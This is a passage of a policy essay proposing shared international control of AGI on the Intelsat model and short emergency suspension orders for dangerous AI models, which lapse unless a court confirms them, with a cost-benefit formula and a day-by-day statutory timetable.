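Countries could also share control. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have suggested Intelsat, the satellite venture founded in 1964, as a model for an international AGI project. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5%. This gave the United States a reason to join without letting it make important decisions alone. However, Intelsat's partners wanted telephone and television service, and a state may be much less willing to share a system that could give it a military advantage.

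### Emergency orders that lapse

The main objection to these procedures is that they are too slow for an emergency, such as criminals using a model to attack hospitals. Surveillance laws address a similar objection by letting officials act at once and justify themselves soon afterwards. The US attorney general can approve emergency wiretaps for foreign intelligence but must apply to a court within seven days. In Britain, a judge must review an urgent surveillance warrant within three working days.

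Whether an order expires or continues by default matters more than its exact time limit. A US national emergency continues if the president renews it each year, and Congress can end it over the president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto. The emergency declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. An order that ends unless a judge confirms it requires the government to justify extending it.

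Short orders also need less evidence. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a suspension would prevent, c its cost per day and d its length in days. A suspension is worthwhile if

p > c × d / H

If an attack would cost $2 billion and suspending a system costs $20 million a day, a seven-day suspension makes sense when the danger has more than a 7% chance of being real, while a 90-day suspension would require a chance of more than 90%.

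Suppose that on a Friday afternoon a security company shows the Commerce Department how to make a new model write working attacks on hospital software. A statute could set this timetable:

| Day | What happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, day 0 | The commerce secretary signs an order naming the model, the dangerous ability and the evidence. The developer suspends public access. A court and two congressional committees receive copies. | There is no valid order |
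| Saturday, day 1 | The developer gets the full technical report. The government announces the order without describing the attack. | The developer may restore access |
| Monday, day 3 | The government asks a judge to confirm the order. Civilian testers report whether other available models can do the same. | The order lapses at midnight |
| Tuesday, day 4 | The judge hears both sides, including lawyers for the developer who are cleared to see the secret evidence. | The judge may delay by one day |
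| Thursday, day 6 | The judge ends the order, narrows it or confirms it for 14 days. | The order lapses at the end of day 7 |
| Day 20 | A confirmed order ends. The government may seek one more period of 14 days, with new evidence. | Access returns |
| Day 34 | Any extension ends. A longer ban needs the ordinary licensing procedure. | Access returns |

The court timetable follows a New York procedure for obscene books that the Supreme Court offered as a model in *Freedman*, with a hearing after one day and a decision within two more days. Under this timetable, the government would have had to defend the June directive to Anthropic before a judge on 16 June, and the directive would have lapsed by the end of 19 June unless the judge approved it.

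The statute should also specify who keeps access. The developer's safety staff and approved outside testers, whatever their nationality, should keep it because they need the model to find a repair. Other government users should lose access when the public does. Otherwise an agency could suspend a model and keep using it for its own operations, gaining a seven-day advantage over everyone else. If hospitals and banks need the model to repair their software, government security teams can have it on the same terms.

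If suspensions expire automatically, a dangerous model could return because a judge was ill or overwhelmed. A second judge on call would reduce that risk at little expense. Judges probably make the opposite mistake more often, upholding an unjustified suspension because they seldom want to overrule a warning about national security. Giving the developer's lawyers the evidence helps, as does the comparison with other models, which can show that a suspension would achieve little. A ban on repeating an order with the same evidence would stop officials from prolonging a suspension through a series of short orders.

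If the hospital attack also works with an open model that people have already downloaded, officials should spend the weekend helping hospitals repair their software.
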